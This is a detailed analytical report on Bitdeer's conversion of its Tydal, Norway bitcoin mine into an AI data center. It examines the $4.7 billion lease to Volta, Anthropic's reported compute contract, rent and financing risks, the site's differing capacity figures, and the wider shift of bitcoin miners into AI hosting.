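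Earlier that month the project had nearly lost its start date. Statnett announced a halt to data center connections as part of an eight-month government pause that Bryhni called "an eternity in the AI industry" (translated from Norwegian; Sævold, 2026, *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?*). Only 6 of the 24 grid reservations up to August 1 could proceed as normal (Sævold, 2026, *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen*). A halt at Tydal could have put the company in breach of contract and cost it a great deal, Viseth reported, but after some hectic hours it learned that it could start as planned.

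Bitdeer's record of delays gives some reason to doubt its schedule for Tydal. In May it still expected to finish the AI conversion at Wenatchee and the first phase at Knoxville, Tennessee, by the end of 2026. By the end of July it had redesigned Knoxville and moved its completion to the third quarter of 2027, and Wenatchee no longer had a completion date. At Massillon, Ohio, late deliveries of electrical components delayed part of a mine. The mining halls at Tydal were also a few months late in 2025.

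Tydal is further along than those projects were, and it has a signed tenant and a contractor with hundreds of people on site. With less than four weeks left, the first phase could still be ready on time. But on November 20 Bryhni described a building site, and Bitdeer had not yet announced that any hall had passed its final tests. A delay of a few weeks would not be surprising. The March date leaves more time, and by then the crews will have done the same work once.

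## The lease to Volta and Anthropic's reported contract, June to December 2026

Bitdeer had no signed tenant for the first three months of the rebuilding. On June 29, 2026, Bitdeer (2026) announced that it had signed a colocation lease for Tydal, but it withheld the tenant's name, the rent and the length of the lease. The lease was not yet in effect, and the company warned that it might never be. It depended on conditions outside Bitdeer's control, including deals the tenant still had to complete with its own customer and suppliers. Bitdeer expected to publish the terms within a month, once the lease took effect.

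Five weeks later, on August 4, Bitdeer (2026) named the tenant as Volta Tydal AS, a subsidiary of Volta, and valued the lease at about $4.7 billion over 16 years. Bloomberg reported the same day that Volta's customer was Anthropic. Bitdeer's shares rose 23 percent before the market opened and then fell back, according to The Block's *Bitdeer stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease* (2026).

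Bitdeer did not say in August whether Volta had met every condition from June. It probably had, because Basit, Bitdeer's strategy chief, had promised details only once the lease was in effect, and by then Volta had a customer and a supplier, Dell. But under the August terms, Bitdeer could still end the lease if Volta missed certain deadlines for arranging bank guarantees.

### What the companies have confirmed

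The project depends on two contracts. Volta leases four data halls from Bitdeer for 16 years, and Anthropic has reportedly agreed to buy $10 billion of computing from Volta over six years.

Bitdeer and Volta have both spoken publicly about the lease. Volta also announced the $10 billion deal but described the customer only as an "AI Lab", according to WowTale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's name and the six-year term come from people who spoke to Bloomberg. They asked for anonymity because the deal was not public, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic signs USD 10 billion computing deal with Volta Infra*. As of August 5, neither Volta nor Anthropic had confirmed that Anthropic was the customer.

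| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Volta leases 121 MW of IT capacity for 16 years, for about $4.7 billion | Bitdeer | Public, with a statement from Volta's chief executive |
| An AI lab is buying $10 billion of computing | Volta | Public, customer unnamed |
| The lab is Anthropic, and the contract lasts six years | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Unconfirmed as of August 5 |
| Banks will back Volta with about $1.3 billion in letters of credit | Bitdeer | Expected, not in place in August |
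| JPMorgan is seeking $5 billion in loans for Volta | Unnamed sources | The companies would not comment |

Many news sites have since called Anthropic the customer. The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* is one example, but it cites Bloomberg, so it is not independent confirmation.

Bloomberg's account is still likely to be right. The amount, landlord and country match Volta's own announcement, so only the customer's name and the contract's length depend on the unnamed sources. Tydal Data Center's description of the customer as a leading American AI laboratory also fits few companies, and even fewer would need to buy $10 billion of computing from a startup.

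### How much of the $10 billion belongs to Tydal

Nobody has disclosed how much of the $10 billion Volta will earn at Tydal. Volta described a $10 billion partnership to develop an "AI factory" with Bitdeer, which suggests that it will earn the whole sum there. But TheEnergyMag, summarizing Bloomberg, wrote that only part of the service would come from the Norwegian site.

A rough estimate based on the number of GPUs suggests that Tydal could account for the entire $10 billion contract. At 200 kilowatts and 72 GPUs per rack, 121 MW can run about 44,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. If Tydal provided the whole contract over six years, Volta would earn about $1.67 billion a year there, or $4.40 per GPU per hour around the clock. That price is believable for a new generation of GPUs. Bitdeer's October 2025 forecast for its own cloud implied about $2.70 an hour, but it covered older GPUs and came before Bitdeer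 raised its H100 prices by about 40 percent.

Volta's costs also suggest that Tydal accounts for most of Anthropic's reported contract. Over six years, Volta will owe about $1.5 billion in rent and perhaps $300 million for electricity. If the computers cost around $5 billion, the total is $6.8 billion before interest. Half of the contract would not cover Volta's costs unless it paid much less for its GPUs, closer to the $50,000 each that Bitdeer paid for its early ones. Bitdeer has also said that all 121 MW will go to the one AI lab.

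### Who is behind Volta

Ricard Boada, now chief executive, and Sofia Gumuzio founded Volta in January 2026. Both are former executives of the infrastructure business of Brookfield, a Canadian investment company. *Anthropic a signé un accord de 10 milliards $ sur six ans*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, gives the founding month. Volta was less than six months old when its lease began to depend on finding a customer.

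Volta raised $300 million in August at a valuation of $2.4 billion, according to *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investors include the American firms Andreessen Horowitz and Altimeter, Nvidia, and Michael Dell, who founded the computer maker Dell. The $300 million would cover about 15 months of rent at Tydal if Volta spent it on nothing else.

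The investors' names are weaker evidence of Volta's strength than they seem. Nvidia will sell the GPUs for Tydal, and Michael Dell's company is the project's technology provider, so both can profit from equipment sales even if their shares in Volta end up worth little. The two investment firms have no such sales, but they invest in many young companies and expect some to fail.

Volta needs far more money than its shareholders have provided, and it will have to borrow most of it. In early August it announced a $5 billion infrastructure program with Azora, a Spanish asset manager, that would not require it to issue new shares. On August 27, Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan had begun asking lenders about a $5 billion debt package for Volta's data centers. Stanciuc noted that nobody had said whether the two $5 billion sums were the same money.

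Volta stood to raise about $5 billion if JPMorgan was finding lenders for the Azora program, and up to $10 billion if the package was separate. The smaller sum roughly matches the likely cost of the computers in Tydal's leased halls, while the larger could equip other sites too. In either case, the financing was only planned in August, because JPMorgan was still sounding out lenders.

The Decoder reported Volta's claim to have secured 1 gigawatt of power for data centers in the near term, more than seven times the gross capacity it is leasing at Tydal. On the August earnings call, Basit described a "development pipeline" of more than a gigawatt. That term is looser than "secured", since a pipeline usually includes sites where a developer has only begun talks.

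### Why Bitdeer chose a new company

Basit told analysts in May that sound credit came first when choosing a tenant for Tydal, but three months later Bitdeer signed with Volta, a company with almost no history. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic’s Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway*, asked what risks customers take on with such a supplier and wrote that the reported contract came with "a sizable construction project attached".

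An analyst asked Bitdeer about the choice of Volta on its August 10 call. Management praised Volta's approach to raising capital and the customer it had found, and called the commercial terms very favorable. It also stressed speed, since Tydal was due to open within months. Basit said Bitdeer had examined whether Volta had the technical ability to install GPUs on a large scale and whether its expected credit support would be enforceable.

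A tenant with a $10 billion customer is worth having, and a large cloud company might have taken longer to sign. But Volta had not yet built a large GPU cluster, so Bitdeer could only judge its plans, staff and suppliers. Volta's credit also depended on banks that had not yet committed.

If Anthropic is the customer, it may also benefit, because buying through Volta gives it computing capacity without borrowing for GPUs or signing a 16-year lease. Volta takes on both in return for a margin.

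### What the rent adds up to

Bitdeer gives the average rent as about $202 per kilowatt of IT capacity per month, including a service fee. The annual and total figures follow from that:

$202 × 121,000 kW × 12 months = about $293 million a year

$293 million × 16 years = about $4.7 billion

Volta's rent and service fee both rise by 3 percent a year, so its first-year payment will be lower than the 16-year average of $293 million. If all the capacity starts at once and the payments total $4.7 billion, Volta will pay about $233 million in the first year, or $160 per kilowatt per month. By year 16, the price will be $250 per kilowatt per month.

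| Lease years | Rent for the period |
|---|---:|
| 1 to 6 | $1.51 billion |
| 7 to 10 | $1.16 billion |
| 11 to 16 | $2.02 billion |
| All 16 | $4.69 billion |

The two halves of the capacity are due to start three months apart, which would lower the rent for the first 12 months by about $29 million. Bitdeer has not said whether the second half will run three months longer.

Volta can extend the lease once, by eight years. If the rent kept rising 3 percent a year, Volta would pay another $3.3 billion, for a total of $8.0 billion over 24 years. Bitdeer advertises the same total, so it appears to have assumed the same yearly increases rather than a higher rent for the extension.

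Volta pays for electricity separately, which would add about $51 million a year at full load and Bitdeer's recent average price. Bitdeer expects to keep about 90 percent of the rent, or $210 million in the first year, after paying the site's operating costs, property taxes and insurance. It has to pay interest, head office costs and income tax out of that.

### The exit after year ten

Volta can end the lease after ten years without paying a fee. Bitdeer disclosed this on August 4, in the same line as the $4.7 billion total, but left it out of the highlights at the top of the announcement. The rent for the first ten years is about $2.7 billion, so 43 percent of the advertised total depends on Volta staying after that.

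The later rent is also worth less today because Bitdeer has to wait for it. At a discount rate of 8 percent, which is common for such projects, all 16 years of rent have a present value of about $2.5 billion, and the first ten years account for $1.8 billion of that. The exit therefore puts about 29 percent of the lease's present value at risk.

Only Volta can use the exit. In year 11 the rent will be about $313 million, or $216 per kilowatt per month. If similar space is cheaper elsewhere in 2037, Volta can leave, or threaten to leave and ask for a discount. If it is more expensive, Volta can stay at the agreed price. The eight-year extension also favors Volta, which will use it only if the price is attractive. Bitdeer bears most of the risk that rents fall and cannot charge more if they rise.

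Moving a working data center is expensive, though, and by 2037 Volta may have little reason to give up a large grid connection. Nobody can forecast demand for a particular kind of computer ten years ahead, and Bitdeer could hardly have expected a new company to commit to 16 years without a way to leave early.

### Six years of income, ten years of rent

Anthropic's reported contract lasts six years, but Volta is committed to its Tydal lease for ten. If both start in early 2027, Volta will owe about $1.16 billion in rent from 2033 to 2036, and no customer has yet committed to covering it. Stanciuc called this the question "any lender will ask first".

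Volta could cover the gap by saving. If the whole $10 billion came from Tydal, and Volta spent $5 billion on computers, all of it borrowed at 8 percent and repaid evenly over six years, interest would come to about $1.5 billion. After rent and electricity, Volta would have about $1.7 billion left for staff, repairs, taxes and profit. Most of the four years' rent could come out of that, but only if shareholders left the money in the company.

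Volta could also keep renting out the old GPUs. Once the loans are repaid, rent and electricity would cost about 90 cents per GPU per hour, a fifth of the $4.40 that Anthropic would have been paying. Volta could cut its price by three-quarters and still pay Bitdeer if nearly all the GPUs still worked and had customers.

The rise in Bitdeer's H100 prices is somewhat encouraging, but computing was scarce in 2026, and the H100 was four years old rather than six to ten. If supply catches up with demand, old GPUs could become hard to rent at a price that covers the cost of the building. Newer GPUs would do more work with the same power, so customers would pay less for the old ones even if their electricity were free.

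Replacing the GPUs would solve that problem, but Volta would have to borrow billions again with perhaps only three or four years left before its exit date. Later racks might also need more cooling than Bitdeer's halls provide. A new contract with Anthropic would make such a loan much easier to get. It is unclear whether the present contract gives Anthropic a right to extend.

The mismatch is a serious risk to Volta, but it does not mean the plan is unsound. Landlords and cloud companies routinely sign longer commitments than their customers do, and profit by finding the next customer. Volta is unusual in having only one large customer in the building and no earlier business that could provide income to cover a gap between customers.

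### The letters of credit

Bitdeer's main protection if Volta fails is a set of letters of credit for about $1.3 billion. If Volta misses its rent, Bitdeer can present a demand that meets the terms of a letter, and the bank that issued it must pay, so Bitdeer can rely on the bank's finances instead of Volta's. The bank then has to recover the money from Volta.

The protection matters more because Volta Tydal AS, which signed the lease, is a Norwegian limited company, and the owner of such a company is not normally responsible for its debts. Bitdeer did not mention a guarantee from the parent company when it announced the terms.

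The $1.3 billion in letters of credit would cover a little over five years of rent from the start, or about half of what Volta must pay before it can leave. If the amount stayed the same, then from about the middle of year six it would cover everything Volta still owed before it could leave. When Anthropic's reported contract ended, the letters would exceed the $1.16 billion due over the next four years. Bitdeer and the banks may have chosen the amount with those four years in mind, though neither has said so. The amount could also shrink over time, as often happens with letters of credit, leaving less protection in the later years.

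On the August call, an analyst pointed out that a chip maker or a giant cloud company had usually backed the tenant in similar deals. Bitdeer's management replied that Tydal would be the first with backing from someone else, and that the structure might become more common because it opened new sources of funding. Management would not discuss the alternatives it had considered.

Banks are good guarantors because they judge and price this kind of risk for a living. But a letter of credit's usefulness depends on its terms, and the banks had not issued these letters when Bitdeer announced them. Bitdeer called them "anticipated" and subject to customary conditions. Webull, in its summary of Bitdeer's operations in July, still described the backing as expected.

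JPMorgan advised Volta on the lease and is reportedly seeking the $5 billion in loans. Its affiliates and another bank, which Bitdeer has not named, are arranging letters of credit. JPMorgan therefore knows Volta's finances well, but it also earns fees from getting the deals done. An arranger does not necessarily risk its own money, because it can pass the obligation on to other banks.

The banks that issue the letters may also compete with the lenders that finance the GPUs. A bank that pays Bitdeer will want Volta to repay it, and Volta's most valuable asset is the contract with its AI customer. The GPU lenders will want first claim on the same contract. The two groups have to agree on who is repaid first, which takes time and may be one reason Bitdeer announced the lease before the letters were ready.

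### What each company could lose

Bitdeer can end the lease if Volta does not arrange the letters by the agreed deadlines. Neither the deadlines nor any penalty is public. This right is most useful before Bitdeer finishes the halls, while it can still look for another tenant. Bitdeer told analysts that it had already put hundreds of millions of dollars into Tydal, including the original mine, so ending the lease would leave it with an expensive building and no rent. Bitdeer would probably give Volta more time first, particularly if Volta's customer still wanted the capacity.

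If Volta went bankrupt after moving in, Bitdeer would lose at least $19 million a month in rent, plus any unpaid electricity bills. If the letters of credit were in place, Bitdeer could draw on the banks while it looked for a new tenant, instead of having to seek payment alongside Volta's other creditors. The halls follow Nvidia's standard design, which should make it easier to find another tenant.

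Volta's lenders would have strong reasons to keep the site running. Their main security would be the GPUs installed in Bitdeer's halls, which can earn money only while they have power and cooling. If Anthropic was paying $1.67 billion a year for the computing at Tydal, the first year's rent would be only 14 percent of that, and the lenders would do better to keep paying Bitdeer and collect from Anthropic than to sell the GPUs second-hand. Large financing deals often give lenders the right to take over a lease, but it is unclear whether Volta's will.

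If Volta failed, Anthropic would lose computing capacity it had planned on, and could also lose any money it had paid in advance. It would have reason to help the lenders keep the cluster running, since another 121 MW would be hard to find at short notice.

A default by Anthropic would hurt Volta most. Volta would still owe rent and loan payments, and it would have to find new customers for some 44,000 GPUs at the market price. The letters of credit would protect Bitdeer but not Volta, because the banks would demand that Volta repay whatever they paid out.

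Bitdeer could also fail to deliver on time. If it handed over the first half of the capacity a month late, it would lose about $10 million in rent. Volta could lose nearly $70 million in revenue that month, if the whole $10 billion comes from Tydal, and would still owe interest on its GPU debt. The published terms do not include compensation for delay, but fears of a breach of contract when Statnett halted connections in November suggest that Bitdeer would have to pay something.

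### Bitdeer's plan to borrow against the lease

Bitdeer wants to borrow against Tydal to pay the remaining construction cost of about $500 million and leave what it calls "significant excess capital" for other AI projects. In this kind of project financing, the lender relies mainly on the rent for repayment and takes the site or the company that owns it as security, so a dependable tenant makes the loan larger and cheaper.

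How much Bitdeer can borrow depends on how many years of rent the lender trusts. Suppose that a lender charges 8 percent, wants equal yearly payments, and requires the site's first-year income of $210 million to be 1.4 times the payment. Bitdeer could then pay $150 million a year, which would support these loans:

| Years the lender counts on | Possible loan |
|---|---:|
| 6, the length of Anthropic's reported contract | $690 million |
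| 10, until Volta may leave | $1.0 billion |
| 16, the full lease | $1.3 billion |

The interest rate and the safety margin are assumptions, but the result supports Bitdeer's claim that the loan could more than cover construction. Even the most cautious lender in the table would provide about $190 million more than the site needs. But without the letters of credit, a lender might not fully rely on any of these periods.

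Sandmark's *Bitdeer Tripled Its Mining Revenue, Lost Money on Every Line* argued that the exit after year ten makes the lease "a different asset to borrow against" and that the bank backing was not yet in place. Bitdeer replied that it did not expect "any meaningful impact" on its financing goals. It did not tell Sandmark whether lenders would discount a 16-year lease with an exit after year ten.

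In the example above, the break reduces the loan by about a quarter. Bitdeer's answer makes sense if it never intended to borrow against all 16 years. A ten-year loan would be repaid by the time Volta could leave, and Bitdeer would keep any rent paid after that.

Bitdeer has good reason to want the money soon. At the end of June, $517 million of its debt was due within a year, slightly more than it held in cash. Nearly all of that debt was owed to a related party, a lender with ties to the company that may be more willing than a bank to extend the loan.

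So far Bitdeer has relied heavily on selling new shares. It raised $457 million that way in the second quarter, partly to keep Tydal on schedule, and in August it prepared to sell up to $1 billion more. The number of shares in its main class grew by 19 percent in the first half of 2026. Money raised from new shares doesn't have to be repaid, but each existing shareholder ends up owning a smaller part of the company. Management said in August that it preferred project loans and expected them to meet much of its remaining funding needs for 2026.

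### The position in the autumn

On November 10, Bitdeer reported a third-quarter net loss of $125.5 million, up from $92.3 million the quarter before, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026). Revenue rose to $320.7 million, but none of it was rent from Volta.

The company also reported about $2.9 billion in signed orders for its own AI cloud. It will need data centers and GPUs to fulfill them, so it could put any money left over from a Tydal loan toward those, and it has more to lose if the loan is late.

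The lease was still in force. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026) lists it among the quarter's highlights, with the same terms as in August ($4.7 billion, 16 years and 121 MW). It is unclear whether the banks have issued the letters of credit, whether JPMorgan has found lenders for Volta, or whether Bitdeer has its project loan. Any of these could have happened without much publicity.

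The letters are Bitdeer's most urgent concern because Volta is due to take over the first halls on December 31. Once Volta's GPUs are inside, ending the lease over missing bank guarantees would be much harder.

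## Why Tydal's capacity is reported as 121, 133 and 180 megawatts

The three capacity figures for Tydal are all correct, but they measure different things. Volta is leasing four halls with an IT capacity of 121 MW and a gross capacity of 133 MW, which includes cooling and losses. The whole campus, including two halls outside the lease, has a gross capacity of 180 MW. Until May 2026 Bitdeer also published a figure of 225 MW, which the site could probably never draw from the grid.

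### The lease and the rest of the campus

Dividing the gross capacity of the leased halls by their IT capacity gives the power usage effectiveness (PUE) that Bitdeer expects:

133 MW ÷ 121 MW = about 1.10

The figures match so closely that Bitdeer probably calculated one from the other. The 121 MW therefore depends on a design assumption about how much gross capacity the halls need for each megawatt of computers. If they needed 1.15 MW on the hottest day, 121 MW of computers would require about 139 MW. Bitdeer would need another 6 MW, most likely from the two halls it has kept.

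Bitdeer divided the campus into three phases in its list of sites at the end of July and gave only the gross capacity of each. The IT figure below for each of the two leased phases is half of 121 MW. The IT figures for the unleased halls and the whole campus are estimates that assume a PUE of 1.1.

| Part of the campus | Gross capacity (MW) | IT capacity (MW) | Ready for service |
|---|---:|---:|---|
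| First leased phase | 66.5 | 60.5 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Second leased phase | 66.5 | 60.5 | First quarter of 2027 |
| Two unleased halls | 47 | about 43 | Second half of 2027 |
| Whole campus | 180 | about 164 | |

The four leased halls average 33 MW each and the two unleased ones 23.5 MW. Bitdeer seems to have moved the original mine's share of the power into the halls that Volta is leasing, though it has not described the split this way. The grid license allowed 40 MW for the original mine and 140 MW for the six halls of the expansion, or about 23.3 MW per hall. At that level, the two unleased halls would have 47 MW and the four leased halls 93 MW. Adding the original mine's 40 MW brings the leased halls to 133 MW.

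On a call in August, an analyst asked why Volta had not taken the whole site. Bitdeer's management replied that it saw "significant potential upside" in keeping 47 MW and had not decided how to use it. Earlier on the call, according to a machine-made transcript, chief executive Jihan Wu said the company had reserved "a little bit less than 15 MW" in Norway for itself. He almost certainly said 50, which fits the 47 MW in the company's own table.

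### How the figures separated

The 180 MW figure came first because Bitdeer hired a contractor before it had a tenant. Bitdeer (2026) announced in March that the conversion would deliver "180 MW of gross installed capacity". The trade press repeated the number, sometimes in headlines such as w.media's *Bitdeer to develop 180 MW AI data center in Norway* (2026).

The two smaller figures appeared with the August lease. According to w.media's *Bitdeer signs US$ 4.7 billion lease agreement for AI data center* (2026), 133 gross MW would support 121 IT MW. Other accounts gave only the 121 MW figure. The Block called it "AI computing capacity", while *Lowenstein Represents Bitdeer in $4.7B, 16-Year Data Center Lease for Norway Campus*, published by Lowenstein Sandler, one of Bitdeer's law firms, called it "critical IT capacity". TheEnergyMag also mentioned the 47 MW in the two additional halls.

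Bitdeer still plans to convert all 180 MW but has found a tenant for only part of it, so the drop of a third between the April and August headlines does not mean that the project has shrunk. The 121 MW and 133 MW figures refer to the same deal and cannot be added together. Their sum, 254 MW, is more than the site can draw.

Investors and lawyers quote 121 MW because Bitdeer sets the rent per kilowatt of IT capacity. A grid company needs the gross figure, 133 MW, because it has to supply the cooling as well as the computers. The contractor is converting the entire site, so 180 MW is the natural figure for its work.

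Confusing these capacity figures leads to mistakes about the rent. The lease averages $2.4 million a year per megawatt of IT capacity. Dividing the same rent by the gross capacity of the leased halls gives $2.2 million, and dividing it by the capacity of the whole campus gives $1.6 million, a third less than the first figure. The last calculation includes two halls that Volta isn't renting, so an analyst who relied on it would wrongly conclude that Bitdeer had agreed to a low rent.

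In May, Bitdeer (2026) expected Tydal to become Norway's largest operational AI data center, but by August the company had changed the wording to "among Norway's largest". It did not explain the change, and the planned capacity was still 180 MW. Bitdeer may have been allowing for competitors, since data center developers at Narvik, in the north, had already reserved 230 MW of grid capacity.

### What happened to 225 MW

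In February, Bitdeer (2026) still listed the original mine at 50 MW and the expansion at 175 MW, with both online and being converted to AI. The 225 MW total did not include any planned extension or a second location.

Bitdeer's strategy chief, Haris Basit, called Tydal a "225 MW facility" on that month's earnings call, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Bitdeer Technologies Group Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). When an analyst asked whether Bitdeer could finish converting all 225 MW by the end of the year, Basit said that was correct. Six weeks later, Bitdeer signed the contract for 180 MW.

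For a while Bitdeer used both numbers. On May 14 its written results still listed 50 MW and 175 MW at Tydal as of the end of April. The same day, in Bitdeer's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Basit told investors that the project would deliver 180 MW. No analyst on the call asked about the difference.

In August, John Todaro, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, asked Bitdeer why Volta had leased only 133 MW at Tydal when he had the site listed at 225 MW. Bitdeer's management answered that the full amount was "actually 180 gross megawatts" and went on to discuss the unleased halls, without explaining the 45 MW difference. For anyone valuing the site, the correction reduces the capacity Bitdeer still has to rent out from 92 MW to 47 MW.

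The 45 MW cut at Tydal is hard to see in Bitdeer's worldwide capacity. That total fell by only 23.3 MW between the end of April and the end of July, from 3,003.5 MW to 2,980.2 MW, because Bitdeer added 21.7 MW at Johor Bahru, Malaysia, over the same period. The Malaysian figure is IT capacity, while the Norwegian one is gross capacity. Both worldwide totals round to 3 gigawatts, the number management usually quotes.

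No public statement from Bitdeer explains the change, but the figures offer a clue. For both the original mine and the expansion, Bitdeer's old figure is exactly 1.25 times what the grid license allows:

40 MW × 1.25 = 50 MW

140 MW × 1.25 = 175 MW

A constant ratio suggests that capacity was counted differently, not that equipment was lost or the grid connection shrank. It is also consistent with the old figures being based on the size of the transformers. Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes, which measure the voltage and current a transformer can carry. The useful power in megawatts can be lower, because the current in some equipment is out of step with the voltage. If engineers assumed that 80 percent of the rating was useful power, they would convert 225 megavolt-amperes to 180 MW. They would get the same result if they planned to load the transformers to only 80 percent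 of what they can carry.

Bitdeer's first AI plan for Tydal supports this reading. The company promised 164 MW of IT capacity, which was implausibly high for the 175 MW phase alone but equals 180 MW divided by a PUE of 1.1. That may be a coincidence, but more likely the planners were already using 180 MW for the whole campus while Bitdeer's published tables still showed 225 MW.

The May and July tables also use "phase" differently. In May, phase 1 was the original 50 MW mine and phase 2 was the 175 MW expansion. In July, phases 1 and 2 are the two halves of Volta's lease, and phase 3 is the pair of unleased halls. Bitdeer also counts all 180 MW in its "online electrical capacity", which means that the site has power, whether or not any computers are using it. The first AI hall was still months from handover.

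### How many computers 121 MW can run

A Vera Rubin rack's power use depends on how hard the operator runs it. At 200 kilowatts per 72-GPU rack, 121 MW of IT capacity could run about 44,000 GPUs if it supplied nothing else, but it also has to power storage, network switches and the ordinary servers that manage the cluster.

The plan for Johor Bahru provides 170 kilowatts of IT capacity per GB300 rack. The rack itself draws around 140 kilowatts, which leaves between a sixth and a fifth of the capacity for this other equipment or in reserve. Tydal's cluster is much larger and may need a different share. The estimates below assume 15 percent, except in the first row.

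| Power per rack | Share for other equipment | Racks | GPUs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 kW | none | 605 | 43,600 |
| 180 kW | 15% | 571 | 41,100 |
| 200 kW | 15% | 514 | 37,000 |
| 230 kW | 15% | 447 | 32,200 |

The leased halls would therefore hold an estimated 37,000 Vera Rubin GPUs in just over 500 racks, half in each phase. The two unleased halls could hold another 13,000. Neither Volta nor Bitdeer has published a count, and Volta may install a different mix of hardware.

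If the whole reported contract is for Tydal, Anthropic appears to be paying about $4.40 per GPU per hour for 44,000 GPUs or $5.10 for 37,000, depending on the allowance for other equipment.

If the companies publish a GPU count, readers will need to check how the GPUs were counted. A Vera Rubin GPU contains two large chips, and Nvidia at first counted each chip as a GPU, so it described the same rack as having 144. Volta's halls would have 74,000 GPUs by that method.

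### Energy over a year

Energy use has to start from gross capacity, since the cooling runs on the same grid connection as the computers:

133 MW × 8,760 hours = 1,165,080 MWh, or about 1.17 TWh

Norway used about 138 TWh of electricity in 2025, judging by its production and surplus. At full load all year, the leased halls would use 0.8 percent of that, and the whole campus would use 1.58 TWh, or 1.1 percent. Calculating from 121 MW instead of 133 MW would understate annual use by about 105 GWh, more than half the output of the nearby Tya hydropower plant.

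These are upper limits, because computers stand idle between jobs and during repairs, and the halls will need less cooling in winter than the gross capacity allows for. At the energy minister's assumed average of 80 percent, the leased halls would account for about 0.7 percent of national electricity consumption.

The conversion does not raise the maximum power Tydal can draw from the grid. The mine had a license for the same 180 MW, and mining rigs also run day and night, so national consumption should differ little from when the site was a mine. But it will be nearly 180 MW higher than in the autumn of 2026, when most of the halls were under construction.

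### Comparing Tydal with other sites

HIVE's Big Boden site in Sweden has 32 MW of gross capacity, and HIVE hopes to lease out 25 MW of IT capacity there. Volta's 121 MW at Tydal is nearly five times that 25 MW. Measuring Tydal's 180 MW against Boden's 25 MW would make Tydal look seven times as large, because it would compare a whole campus's gross capacity with the IT capacity for a single tenant.

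Neither OneQode nor Bitzero has made clear whether the 110 MW in their Namsskogan lease is gross or IT capacity. If it were IT capacity, the site would need about 121 MW at Tydal's expected PUE, slightly more than its two new 60 MW transformers can supply. The figure is therefore probably gross, unless Bitzero also plans to use the mine's existing transformers. At the same PUE, 110 MW of gross capacity would run about 100 MW of computers.

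A fair comparison of two sites uses IT capacity for both and counts only halls at the same stage, whether planned, leased or running. If an owner gives only gross capacity, dividing it by the expected PUE gives a rough IT figure. If an announcement does not specify gross or IT capacity, assuming gross is safer.

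## Why miners worldwide moved into AI hosting, and how Tydal compares

North American miners have been turning their sites into AI data centers since 2024, often on a larger scale than at Tydal. Core Scientific, an American mining company, had leased about 1,100 MW to AI tenants by July 2026, nine times what Volta is leasing (Core Scientific, 2026). Mining revenue barely covered the cost of new rigs, while AI companies were offering to rent sites with large grid connections for ten years or more.

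### What squeezed the miners

Bitcoin's software halves the mining reward about every four years. In April 2024, the reward for adding a batch of payments fell from 6.25 bitcoins to 3.125. Miners also collect fees, but these are usually small. They add a batch about every ten minutes, so their combined reward fell from about 900 bitcoins a day to about 450, while their power bills stayed the same.

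A rising price made up for the halving at first. Bitcoin passed $120,000 in October 2025 but then fell. Bitdeer's mining revenue for the third quarter of 2026, reported by EconoTimes, works out to about $72,000 per bitcoin produced. By December 3 the price was about $56,000, according to Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026), an AI-written analysis of company filings.

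Miners also compete for a fixed number of coins. The software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing about every two weeks, so batches keep arriving at the same pace however many rigs are running. A new rig therefore takes its share from the others. TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* (2026) gives a low of 57.5 quintillion guesses a second in June 2021, when a Chinese ban had just shut down roughly half the network. In the last quarter of 2025 the average was 1,071 quintillion. Even if the 2021 low is doubled to offset the ban, a rig that ran throughout would have lost almost 90 percent of its share.

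This is why rigs lose value so quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, depreciation and share-based pay cost Bitdeer's own mining business $79.8 million, nearly as much as the $84.7 million it spent on electricity. With these charges included, the business made a small gross loss on revenue of $168.4 million. A miner can ignore depreciation for a while, but eventually it has to replace its rigs or accept a shrinking share of the coins mined.

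Many miners raised cash by selling bitcoin. CryptoSlate's *Public miners dump record BTC and are pivoting to AI* reported that listed mining companies sold more bitcoin in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. Bitdeer mined 2,694 bitcoins in the second quarter but held 150 at the end of June, down from 1,502 a year earlier. Some of the industry's sales paid for the move to AI, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bitcoin's First Q1 Hashrate Drop in Six Years* (2026), a company blog post that draws on research by the investment firm CoinShares.

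### What AI companies wanted from them

Anthropic's contracts give an idea of the demand. In April 2026 it secured up to 5,000 MW of capacity from Amazon, and it has arranged about 3,500 MW of Google's AI chips through Broadcom, as TheEnergyMag noted in its report on the Volta deal. The two deals total about 70 times the IT capacity Volta is leasing at Tydal. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion by then, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. A company growing that fast can often get chips before a utility can connect a new site to the grid, and miners already had connected sites.

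A recent deal suggests what a grid connection is worth. Core Scientific paid about $233 million for land and power in Hunt County, Texas, where it expects about 430 MW of gross capacity. That is roughly $540,000 per megawatt before construction.

The other deal involves Hut 8, a former mining company that now develops data centers. Hut 8 (2026) announced on December 1 an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with an unnamed developer of frontier AI models for about 200 MW that already has power. Hut 8 also gave American Bitcoin, a mining company it controls, 45 days' notice to clear rigs from about 200 MW, apparently the same capacity. According to Basis Desk, American Bitcoin expects to receive about $243 million over three years for leaving, or $1.2 million per megawatt.

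Hut 8 is on both sides of that payment, so the amount is not an arm's-length price. Outside shareholders still seemed content, as American Bitcoin's shares rose nearly 8 percent, according to Reuters' *American Bitcoin shares jump on US$460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal* (2026). The US$460 million also covers sites that Hut 8 may clear later. Hut 8 can afford the payment, which equals about seven months of the income it expects from the new lease.

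Bitdeer avoided this expense at Tydal because it had bought its landlord in 2024 and owns most of the rigs it runs. At the Hunt County price, Tydal's 180 MW would be worth about $97 million, nearly three times what Bitdeer paid, excluding share options, for its two Norwegian landlords.

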